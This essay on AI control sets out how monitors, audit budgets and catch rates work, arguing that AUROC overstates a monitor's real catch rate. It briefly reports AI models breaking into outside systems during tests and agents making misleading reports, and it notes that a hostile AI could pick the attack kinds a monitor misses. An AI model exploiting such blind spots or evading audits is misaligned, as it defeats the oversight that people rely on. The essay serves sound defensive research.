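# Monitor detection metrics versus whole-protocol safety in AI control

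## Monitors, audits and the protocol around them

AI control is the practice of arranging an AI system's work so that serious harm stays unlikely even if the system is trying to cause it. It differs from alignment, the attempt to build a system that has no inclination to cause harm. Control researchers plan for the possibility that alignment fails. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), places the field next to control engineering, in which engineers regulate a running machine through feedback. AI control is harder because a very capable AI system may actively work against the people correcting it.

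Most developers of advanced AI already use some form of monitoring, though with varying rigour. A monitor is a model or classifier that gives each output or run of an AI system a suspicion score. Scoring an output doesn't stop it, so the monitor is used as part of a protocol, which also includes the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious, the audits, and what people do when an audit finds something. Much of the published measurement concerns the monitor, but whoever has to approve a deployment needs to know about the whole protocol.

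### One run from start to finish

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step it reads the record so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as a command line or an email client, and the tool's output joins the record for the next step. A run is one task from beginning to end. For example, an employee at a company that uses an agent for software work might ask it to fix a failing test in a payment program. The agent opens some files, changes a few lines, runs the test again and reports back.

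In nearly all runs, the agent does only its assigned task. The protocol exists for the run in which it does something else as well. An attack is an act by which the AI system deliberately works towards the harm that the protocol is meant to prevent. Some real cases are hard to classify because it is unclear whether they count as deliberate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributed them to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task, and found no attempt to evade oversight. A monitor should catch behaviour like that too, but control also has to work against a system that tries to act when nobody is looking, which a merely reckless system does not do.

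The monitor scores the agent's run. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe a monitor by which part of the record it sees, at which steps it gives a score, and how it arrives at that score. Their monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and many average five ratings to make the score more stable. Their benchmark covers misuse, where an outsider steers the agent towards harm. In AI control, as they note, the agent itself is the adversary, so harm can enter only through its own actions.

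The most capable model available, a natural choice for the monitor, is often the model being monitored. A company that distrusts it as a worker has much the same reason to distrust it as a monitor. Singapore AISI's list of research problems therefore includes how to monitor a smarter, untrusted system with a combination of humans and weaker systems that people trust more.

The runs with the highest scores go to audit, a closer and more resource-intensive examination by people or a trusted tool. Suppose the payment run scored 8 because the agent opened a file of passwords. The auditor reads the full record, sees that the test needed a database login, and clears the run. If the record had shown the agent sending those passwords to an outside address, an auditor who noticed this would have confirmed an attack. Whether the auditor notices an attack is separate from whether the monitor does.

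Protocols then differ a good deal in how they respond. The mildest response is to block the single action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stronger response, used by a classifier for its test environments. When a model tries to escape the environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Blocking the action before a human reviews it matters when the harm can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which its owner cannot recall.

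A company can also withdraw the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model for long tasks, the company observed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access. It restored limited access after doing further alignment work and adding monitoring of whole runs. Withdrawing a model prevents any harmful actions it would have taken later, as well as the one that was caught, so a monitor with the same scores can prevent far more harm in a protocol that withdraws the model than in one that only blocks the action.

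### Why the audit budget comes first

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares a language model that audits every action with one that audits only the actions picked out by a simpler filter. The full audit recognised 81.5% of the unsafe runs, so even auditing every action missed nearly a fifth of them. Adding the filter, after tuning, reduced the auditing model's use of tokens, the units of text such models read and write, by 69%. It also lowered detection to 72.8% of the unsafe runs and false alarms from 11.8% to 5.9% of the safe runs. The test set was small, with 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, and unsafe runs made up a far larger share of it than they would in ordinary work.

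Human review time is scarcer than tokens. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents like the four above, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, a little under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes a transcript, that second review would have taken people more than 400 working years. In the company's regular monitoring of internal use, about 50 runs a week reach manual review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report of that name.

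Human review can fall behind even when the flags are good. Anthropic ran automated checks on its training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, and a human had to judge every environment the checks flagged. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and defects were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

Protocol designers usually start from the audit budget, which is the share of all items that auditors can examine, and set the monitor's threshold to flag about that share. Pramod and colleagues also say that in practice review capacity, rather than a target for the proportion of correct flags, determines where a monitor operates. When attacks are rare, nearly all flagged items are harmless however good the monitor is, so the budget effectively caps false alarms. Control evaluations commonly fix a small budget, and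 Pramod and colleagues report that an early study used 2%.

The analysis has to start from a fixed audit budget, because nobody can say how many audits safety requires without first working out how the protocol performs with some given number. It can then be repeated with other numbers. In principle, it seems right that a company should work out how many audits safety requires and then hire the auditors. If a protocol looks dangerous with a 1% budget, that is a good reason to increase the budget or run fewer tasks.

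### A running example

The company's agent completes 100,000 runs a month, ten of which contain an attack. The auditors can examine 1,000 runs, a budget of 1%.

Each of the ten attacks is an attempt to get a copy of the agent's weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the company's network. Once a copy is outside, the company cannot get it back. The example also assumes that any attack nobody stops will succeed. This is a cautious assumption, since real attacks can fail through incompetence, and it keeps the arithmetic simple.

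A thousand audits a month is a generous allowance compared with 50 runs a week. If each audit takes an hour, it is full-time work for six or seven people, and auditing every run would take more than six hundred. If the auditors chose their 1,000 runs at random, they would find an attack about once every ten months. With a perfect monitor, they would see all ten attacks every month, but the other 990 audits would still be of harmless runs, so an auditor in this company could go weeks without seeing an attack.

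The figure of ten is an assumption. In a real deployment nobody knows how many attacks there are, and the most likely number may well be zero. But a safety claim in AI control is about what happens if the system does attack, so any calculation has to assume a number of attacks.

### Two questions to ask of it

To measure how well its monitor separates attacks from harmless work, the company can have it score runs already known to be one or the other. The result is often summarised as the AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless run. Another team can repeat the measurement on the same runs, and can use it to compare two monitors fairly without guessing how common attacks are.

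AUROC leaves out most of the protocol, however. It would be the same if the company had ten auditors or none, if the auditors approved every attack they reviewed, or if half of the agent's work took place on machines the monitor doesn't cover. An ordinary detection score also gives full credit for a flag that arrives after the damage is done. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks in which a user spreads a harmful task over several requests. Yet all the monitors did poorly on those attacks when the researchers gave credit only for a first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm.

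The measured result also depends on whose attacks the company used. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results probably overestimate actual safety, because a real adversary can always be more inventive than the people who wrote the test.

The company can instead ask for the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that the defined irreversible harm happens at least once in a stated period under the whole protocol. This is much closer to what the person approving the deployment wants to know, but it has no meaning without a defined harm, a period and an assumed adversary.

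The harm has to be defined precisely enough that two people looking at the same events would agree on whether it had happened. "A copy of the weights leaves the network" is precise enough, but "the agent undermines the company" is too vague. Whether a protocol counts as safe also depends on which harm is chosen, because a protocol that guards the weights well may do little against an agent that quietly spoils research results.

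The time period of a risk estimate is easy to forget. A 1% chance of catastrophe per month is about 11% over a year if the months are independent, so readers who don't know the period can think the risk is roughly ten times higher or lower than it is.

The adversary is the hardest of these to specify. It matters how many attacks the system makes, how skilful they are, and whether it chooses its occasions or strikes at random. It matters just as much whether the probability of catastrophe already includes the chance that the system is not hostile. Suppose the company's protocol would allow a catastrophe with probability 20% against a system that attacks ten times a month, and an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is such a system. If the agent poses no risk otherwise, the overall probability is 1%. Both figures are legitimate, but readers learn very little from a safety report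 that gives one without saying which it is. Control is meant to hold when trust in the system turns out to be misplaced, so the conditional figure, 20% here, is the one that describes the protocol. The 1% figure also depends on how likely the agent is to be hostile.

The catastrophe probability does not show which part of the protocol is weak, so an engineer cannot tell from it alone what to repair. It also leaves out lesser harms and the honest work lost when the protocol stops it. Nobody can measure the probability directly, since that would mean running the deployment many times and counting the catastrophes. An evaluator has to estimate it from parts, some measured and some assumed. Singapore AISI still lists quantifying the joint success of several control measures as a research direction, which suggests that no settled method exists.

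The decision to deploy depends on assumptions that the detection figure does not cover. If the evaluator publishes only that figure, whoever approves the deployment makes those assumptions without stating them, and nobody else gets the chance to object.

Catastrophe can be likely under a protocol even when its monitor has excellent detection metrics, and unlikely even when those metrics are mediocre.

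## Reading AUROC and the catch rate

AUROC and the catch rate are calculated from the same list of scores, but they can disagree, and a short list is enough to show how. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016), an encyclopedia entry, gives a classifier's scores on ten positive and ten negative examples. In the table below, the positives stand for attacks and the negatives for harmless runs.

| Runs | Scores, highest first |
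|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.98, 0.93, 0.87, 0.84, 0.73, 0.67, 0.57, 0.43, 0.34, 0.18 |
| Harmless runs | 0.79, 0.62, 0.54, 0.48, 0.37, 0.28, 0.24, 0.12, 0.09, 0.03 |

### From scores to a curve

If the company flags every run that scores above 0.65, it flags six of the ten attacks and one of the ten harmless runs, for a catch rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If it lowers the threshold to 0.50, it flags one more attack and two more harmless runs, which raises the rates to 70% and 30%. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of attacks caught or the number of audits required.

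The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all these pairs of rates, with the catch rate on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner and follows the twenty runs from the highest score to the lowest, moving one step up for each attack and one step right for each harmless run. Flach's scores give four steps up, one right, two up, one right, and so on to the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything.

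A monitor that scored runs at random would give a curve close to the rising diagonal. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. For monitors in between, the steeper the curve, the more attacks further audits would catch. Flach shows that the slope between two thresholds is the share of attacks that score between them divided by the share of harmless runs that score between them. Most curves start steep and then flatten, so the first hundred audits usually find more attacks than the next hundred.

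### What the area measures

AUROC is the area under this curve. In Flach's example, the area divides into ten columns, each a tenth of the plot wide and as tall as the catch rate at that point. The heights are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. The area is their average, 0.80.

Each column's height is also the share of attacks that score higher than one particular harmless run. The first column is 0.4 tall because four of the ten attacks score higher than the top harmless run. Over all ten columns, the attack scores higher in 80 of the 100 possible pairs of one attack and one harmless run, so the area of 0.8 equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless run. A tie would count as half a pair, which matters for monitors that score on a coarse scale.

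Flach gives another reading that is more useful to someone with an audit budget. AUROC is the catch rate to expect if the company picks a harmless run at random and sets the threshold just above that run's score. This equals the average catch rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Since the catch rate never falls as the false-positive rate rises, at least half of that average comes from thresholds at which the monitor flags more than half of all harmless runs.

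In the running example, attacks are so rare that the audit budget of 1% is practically the same as a false-positive rate of 1%. Any threshold further to the right would exceed the budget, so 99% of the plot's width describes thresholds the company will never use. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) similarly notes that AUROC gives every false positive the same weight, wherever it falls in the ranking. But when an auditor reads only the top of the list, a harmless run takes up an audit if it ranks 500th and not if it ranks 50,000th.

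In an extreme case, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks. Suppose the company's security team has the agent carry out 1,000 authorised break-in tests a month, and the monitor gives those runs the highest scores. The ten real attacks come next, above the other 98,990 harmless runs. The AUROC is 0.99, but the auditors use their whole budget on the security team's tests and never see an attack.

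With a false-positive budget of 1%, an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a catch rate above zero. Thresholds with false-positive rates above 1% can contribute up to 0.99 to the area under the curve, so only an AUROC higher than that guarantees some catches within the budget. An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a catch rate of at least 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but with a budget of 0.1%, the catch rate could still be zero.

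### The textbook model

Most monitors are not that extreme, but estimating the catch rate that an AUROC usually implies requires an assumption about the shape of the scores. The usual assumption is that harmless scores and attack scores both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* describes this as perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve. The model's only parameter is the separation d, the distance between the two averages measured in standard deviations.

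Put the average harmless score at 0 and the average attack score at d, and write Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The difference between a random attack score and a random harmless score is then also normal, with average d and standard deviation √2. The chance that this difference is positive is Φ(d/√2), and that chance is the AUROC. Turning the equation round gives the separation:

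d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

For a false-positive rate of f, the threshold has to sit at Φ⁻¹(1 − f), the point that a share f of harmless scores exceed. The catch rate is the share of attack scores above the same point:

catch rate = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

An AUROC of 0.95, for example, gives Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645 and d = 2.33. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is also 2.33, so it falls on the average attack score, and half of the attacks get past it.

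| AUROC | Separation d | Catch rate at 1% false positives | Catch rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 58% |

These catch rates are lower than most people would guess from the AUROC. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives a rough guide that rates an AUROC of 0.9 to 1.0 as "excellent". In the running example, a monitor at the bottom of that range would send three of the ten monthly attacks to an auditor and let the other seven through. Catch rates can also differ widely between monitors with similar AUROCs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about a fifth of attacks, while one with an AUROC of 0.99 catches more than half.

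Real curves may not follow the model, and its weak point is the assumption of equal spread. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the general version, which lets the two groups have different spreads. If b is the harmless spread divided by the attack spread, and a is the distance between the averages divided by the attack spread, then the catch rate is Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(f)) and the AUROC is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)).

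Two monitors with the same AUROC of 0.95 can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. If the first monitor's attack scores are twice as spread out as its harmless scores, it catches 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 62% at 0.1%. If the second monitor's attack scores are half as spread out as its harmless scores, it catches 16% and 0.6%. The wide spread helps because it puts many attack scores far above any harmless score, though it also leaves others well within the harmless range. Either spread is plausible. A mix of crude and subtle attacks would give a wide spread, while attacks that one team wrote to one recipe might give a narrow one.

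Under equal spread, a ROC curve is symmetric about the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, so an asymmetric curve suggests that the assumption fails. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills*, a study of how well people hear differences between sounds, used this check on individual listeners and shows one whose curve fits the assumption and another whose curve clearly violates it. An evaluator who has a monitor's whole curve can run the same check, but can also read the catch rate directly off the curve, so only readers who have just the AUROC need the formula.

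The equal-spread formula can greatly overestimate the catch rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report honestly on everyday tasks, such as returning an order, when something in the task puts pressure on them. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect misleading reports. For one probe, with an AUROC of 0.979, the formula predicts a catch rate of 79% at a 2% false-positive rate and 71% at a 1% rate. The probe caught 56.8% of the misleading runs at the 2% rate and only 18.9% at the 1% rate.

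The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues counted catches per run but false positives per turn, and their runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per turn could mean a false alarm in about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs. The measured catch rates are therefore probably too high for a company that audits whole runs. Still, tightening the threshold from a 2% to a 1% false-positive rate lost two thirds of the catches, which nobody could have predicted from an AUROC of 0.979.

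### When the lower AUROC catches more

A monitor with a much lower AUROC can also be the better one. Suppose a monitor scores 60% of attacks above every harmless run but cannot distinguish the other 40% from harmless runs. It might perfectly recognise one way of copying the weights but no others.

Its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, because the 60% of attacks that are recognisable always score higher than a random harmless run, and the other 40% score higher half of the time. This value is on the border between "fair" and "good" on the metabolomics tutorial's scale. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor catches all of the recognisable attacks and 1% of the others, or 60.4% of all attacks. The monitor in the table with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% at the same rate.

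With 1,000 audits a month, the 0.80 monitor catches about six attacks out of ten and the 0.95 monitor catches about five. With only 100 audits, the 0.80 monitor still catches about six, but the 0.95 monitor catches about two. With 10,000 audits, the 0.95 monitor catches between eight and nine, and the 0.80 monitor between six and seven. The order changes because their ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 2%. If one curve were above the other everywhere, the monitor with the higher AUROC would also have the higher catch rate at any audit budget. When the curves cross, which monitor catches more attacks depends on the budget.

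Flach describes a more extreme case, in which a classifier gives half of the positives the highest scores and the other half the lowest. Its AUROC is 0.50, the same as random guessing. As a monitor, though, it would catch half of all attacks with hardly any false positives. That equals the catch rate of the monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 at a false-positive rate of 1%, and is more than double that monitor's catch rate at 0.1%.

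Blind spots still matter because the 60% is an average over the attacks in the test, and an AI system that knew which kinds of attack the monitor misses would presumably choose those.

### Catch rates at fixed low false-positive rates

The obvious remedy is to report the catch rate at false-positive rates that people can tolerate. Much of the push for this in machine learning came from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) studied methods for guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on hospital files, a confident, correct guess about even one patient breaches privacy. Earlier papers had mostly judged such methods by average accuracy or AUROC.

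Carlini and colleagues compare two methods. One identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right with probability 50.05% about anybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first exposes real people while the second is useless. The first method's AUROC is also barely above chance. By the arithmetic above, identifying 0.1% of members with certainty gives an AUROC of 0.5005 (the paper puts it at about 0.51).

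They then tried a simple published method on an image classifier, which labels an image as training data if the classifier's error on it is low. The method was right about 60% of the time on an even mix of training images and new ones, but its advantage over chance came entirely from recognising the new images. Among the 1% of images it most confidently labelled as training data, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It found no training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

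Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (for a monitor, the catch rate) at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They note that other areas of computer security already did this. They prefer these two rates to measures such as the share of flags that are correct, because neither rate depends on how common positives are, which is usually unknown.

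They also recommend plotting the whole ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary plot, false-positive rates between 0 and 1% take up a hundredth of the width, so two monitors that differ only there look identical. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold step has the same width, so the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. Later privacy papers followed this practice. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) uses log-log plots to show what happens at low false-positive rates, and *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* reports results for false-positive rates down to zero.

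A forum post, *PSA*, proposes the same standard for work on AI alignment. It asks researchers to state the catch rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on log-log axes. Its author, who comes from privacy research, had been reading an Anthropic post about classifiers for detecting sleeper agents, which are models with hidden bad behaviour that some trigger sets off. The AUROCs in that post were all between 97% and 99%, which gave readers little basis for choosing between the classifiers. The graphs included a close-up of false-positive rates from 0 to 5%, from which a reader could estimate the catch rate at 1% but not at 0.1%. A commenter agreed with the proposal and supplied the catch rates and log-log plot for the sleeper-agent classifiers.

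*PSA* correctly argues that rare events matter a lot in both privacy and AI control, but they matter for different reasons. A method that exposes one patient in a thousand seriously breaches privacy, whereas a monitor that catches one attack in a thousand is close to worthless. AI control focuses on low false-positive rates because the audit budget limits how many runs a team can check. A team that could audit 20% of all runs should look at the catch rate at a false-positive rate of about 20%.

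The difference also affects how to plot the curve. On a logarithmic vertical axis, catch rates of 90% and 99% are almost at the same height, though a monitor with the lower rate misses ten times as many attacks. This matters little to privacy researchers because they care about small success rates. For a good monitor, it makes more sense to keep the logarithmic scale for false positives and use a linear one for the catch rate.

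### Partial areas

The partial AUC is a compromise between the area under the whole ROC curve and a single point on it. Medical statisticians have used it for a long time. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* reviews the idea and defines it as the area under the curve between two chosen false-positive rates. The range is usually at the left of the plot, because the high false-positive rates on the right may be irrelevant or clinically unacceptable.

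The raw partial AUC is hard to read because even a perfect monitor scores only 0.01 on a band from 0 to 1%. Dividing by the width of the band can fix this, since it gives the average catch rate within the band. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* does this with a band from 0 to 10%, because biologists can follow up only the first few candidates on the list. On the band from 0 to 1%, the 0.95 monitor averages about 38% and the 0.80 monitor about 60%, so the partial AUC ranks the two correctly for this budget.

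Another fix rescales the partial area so that 0.5 again means chance and 1 means perfect. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives the formula for a band that ends at a false-positive rate of β:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (partial AUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2))

Here β²/2 is the area for an uninformative monitor and β is the area for a perfect one. With β at 1%, the 0.80 monitor stays at 0.80 and the 0.95 monitor drops to about 0.69.

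A band and a point can still give different results. The review of partial AUC describes McClish's comparison of two curves for one person reading CT scans with and without the patient's clinical history. The difference was statistically significant at a false-positive rate of exactly 10%, but not over the whole range from 0 to 10%. Only the point matters to a company that always spends its full audit budget, because the rest of the band covers lower false-positive rates, which would leave part of the budget unused. The band is more useful if the budget may shrink, or if there are too few runs to estimate a single point well. *A boosting method for maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve* notes that a sufficiently narrow band is roughly equivalent to the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

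### Where AUROC is the better measure

AUROC is still useful for some decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends different metrics for different decisions. When the number of items to flag is fixed, it recommends metrics of what the top of the list contains. One of these is recall at K, the share of all positives that appear among the K highest scores. With K set to 1,000, this is the company's catch rate at its audit budget. The paper recommends AUROC when the cut-off is still uncertain, as it is for a researcher choosing between two monitor designs long before anyone has hired auditors.

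AUROC also needs no threshold, which is partly why Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose it as their main measure in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They compared several kinds of probe whose scores are on different scales. One kind has scores centred on zero and another does not, so a threshold that suits the first is meaningless for the second. AUROC depends only on the order of each probe's scores, so it can be used to compare the probes directly.

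Some objections to AUROC apply equally to any replacement, and *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) criticizes an earlier paper against AUROC for raising such objections. A catch rate at a false-positive rate of 1% is closer to what the company needs, but it too leaves out the auditors and depends on whose attacks the company used in the test.

The strongest practical argument for AUROC is that it uses all the data. The catch rate at a false-positive rate of 1% depends on where the top 1% of harmless scores begins. In a test with 200 harmless runs, that cutoff depends on only two runs, and one unusual run can change the result a lot. Bajwa and Poesio also report true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, but they leave the entry blank for any test set with fewer than 100 negatives. One of their deception sets has 27 honest examples and 27 deceptive ones.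 A single false alarm there gives a false-positive rate of 3.7%, so the set can't be used to measure the catch rate at 1%, while AUROC still uses all 729 pairs of honest and deceptive examples.

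## Measuring the catch rate at the audit budget

The company in the running example can audit 1% of its runs, so it needs the catch rate at the threshold that flags about that many. To measure this, it first scores a large sample of harmless runs and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. It then scores a set of test attacks and calculates the share above the same threshold.

The company should fix the threshold before it looks at any test results. If it tries several and keeps the one with the best result, the monitor will probably do worse on new attacks than it did in the test. Pramod and colleagues saw this effect with attacks spread over several requests. They counted a catch only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. The monitors built on one model did about 12 percentage points better on average when thresholds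 were chosen on the evaluation data itself than when they were fixed on separate harmless runs.

Ordinary traffic can serve as the harmless sample, even though it may contain attacks. If ten of 100,000 runs are attacks, at worst all ten score at the top and shift the threshold by ten places in a list of 1,000 flagged runs.

A company with several monitors has to apply its audit budget to their combined flags. Srivastava and Paul (2026) report in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a benchmark of fraud in payments by AI agents, that seven detectors each set to flag 10% of legitimate traffic would together send 47% of it to review. The benchmark therefore combines the detectors into one score and sets a single threshold on it.

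### Audit budget and false-positive rate

This procedure fixes the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, whereas the audit budget is a share of all runs. A simple sum connects the two:

share flagged = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The base rate is the share of all runs that are attacks, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. If the monitor catches half of the attacks, the 1,000 flagged runs contain five attacks and 995 harmless runs. The false-positive rate is then 995 out of 99,990, or about 1%.

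The two rates diverge when attacks are common. If 1,000 of the 100,000 runs were attacks, the textbook monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would use its 1,000 flags on about 420 attacks and 580 harmless runs. Because attacks would take up so many of the flags, the false-positive rate would fall to about 0.6% and the catch rate would drop from 50% to 42%.

Many test sets contain as many attacks as harmless items. On such a set, a team that flagged the top 1% of all items would catch at most 2% of the attacks, even with a perfect monitor. The team should instead set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of the harmless items.

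### Why nearly all flags are false

Only five of the 1,000 flagged runs are attacks, so the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 0.5%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a classic computer security paper, explains this effect using a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

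The base rate in the running example is also one in 10,000. At that rate, even a monitor that caught 99% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 1%.

Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumes that each intrusion affects ten records, which gives 100,000 events a day, and that two of these are intrusions. A detector that catches both and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events produces about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, that share falls only to 58%. But if it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion. He concludes that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability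 to recognise intrusions.

In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even detectors based on explicit rules could reach 1 false alarm in 100,000 while catching 50% to 70% of intrusions. By 2000 he had compared this target with published tests. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour mostly fell far short of it, but some that looked for known signs of attack came close. He left open whether they would do as well outside the tests.

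These figures depend on what counts as one item. If the rate of 1 in 100,000 applied to each log record instead of each event, there would be ten false alarms a day, and only a sixth of all alarms would be real. The company likewise has to say whether its 1% refers to runs or to single actions.

A precision of 0.5% is fifty times what random audits would achieve. Once the budget is fixed, precision depends only on the catch rate and a guess about the number of attacks. If there were 20 attacks a month instead of ten, precision would double without any change to the monitor. Low precision still matters to the people doing the audits, because Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms.

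A monitor's precision can be much higher on a benchmark than in deployment. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 items, half of them misbehaviour. On that set, a monitor that caught 90% of the misbehaviour and flagged 10% of the harmless items would have a precision of 90%. In the running example, the same monitor would flag about 10,000 runs a month, of which nine would be attacks.

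*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but a detector is useless if people ignore its alarms. An audit budget fixes in advance how many alarms people will investigate.

### A catch rate belongs to a budget

The benchmark by Srivastava and Paul shows how much the catch rate depends on the audit budget. It covers agents that buy services without a human confirming each payment. The researchers generated artificial traffic from the aggregate statistics of a real payment service and added 20 kinds of fraud, such as overcharging, duplicate charges and payments above the agent's limit.

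They tried to make sure that no simple cut-off would give the fraud away. Honest prices in the benchmark also move, for example, and 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price. Overcharging sellers ask for between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quoted price, so the two groups overlap. The researchers fitted thresholds on clean traffic only and measured the results on separate test traffic. They repeated this for four review budgets with the same detectors:

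| Review budget | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise either a 69% or a 26% fraud catch rate for these detectors. In the table, raising the budget from 5% to 10% caught no more fraud, so a larger budget doesn't always help. A likely cause is that the scores were too coarse for the detectors to use the extra budget. At the 10% budget, the fitted threshold flagged only 6.5% of clean test sessions.

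The averages hide large differences between kinds of fraud. At the 10% budget, the detectors caught more than 88% of each of five kinds, but flagged eight others no more often than clean sessions. They caught only 3% of overcharging, and Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

One of the 20 kinds is a control that none of the detectors can detect, in which a seller takes the full price but delivers a cheaper service. The detectors flagged 4% of these sessions, about the same rate as for clean ones. An evaluator can add a similar control to any monitor test. If the monitor flags these undetectable "attacks" more often than clean items, it must be responding to something else about the test items.

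Two monitors are also hard to compare if their false-positive rates differ. On four kinds of fraud that might show up in an agent's written reasoning, a language model caught 26% on average and a set of hand-written patterns caught 20%, but the language model also flagged 13.3% of clean items and the patterns flagged none. A company with a 1% audit budget couldn't use the language model at that threshold.

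Most of this fraud comes from outsiders, and the same people wrote both the fraud and several of the detectors, so the percentages are weak evidence about attacks by an AI system. But any monitor's catch rate depends on the audit budget.

### Too few harmless runs

The patterns' true false-positive rate could be higher than the measured zero. Srivastava and Paul also tested the patterns on 80 pieces of legitimate reasoning from a model that had never seen them. They found no false alarms but reported a rate of at most 3.8%. They calculated this bound with the rule of three, by which an event that doesn't occur in n independent trials has a true rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

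The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the rate were any higher, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, reminds surgeons in particular not to assume that a technique is safe because no patient has been harmed so far. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in their trials.

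A monitor would need to raise no false alarms on 300 harmless runs to support a claim that its false-positive rate is below 1%, and on 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The rule also applies to missed attacks, so a monitor that catches all 30 attacks in a test could still miss up to 10% of attacks of the same kind.

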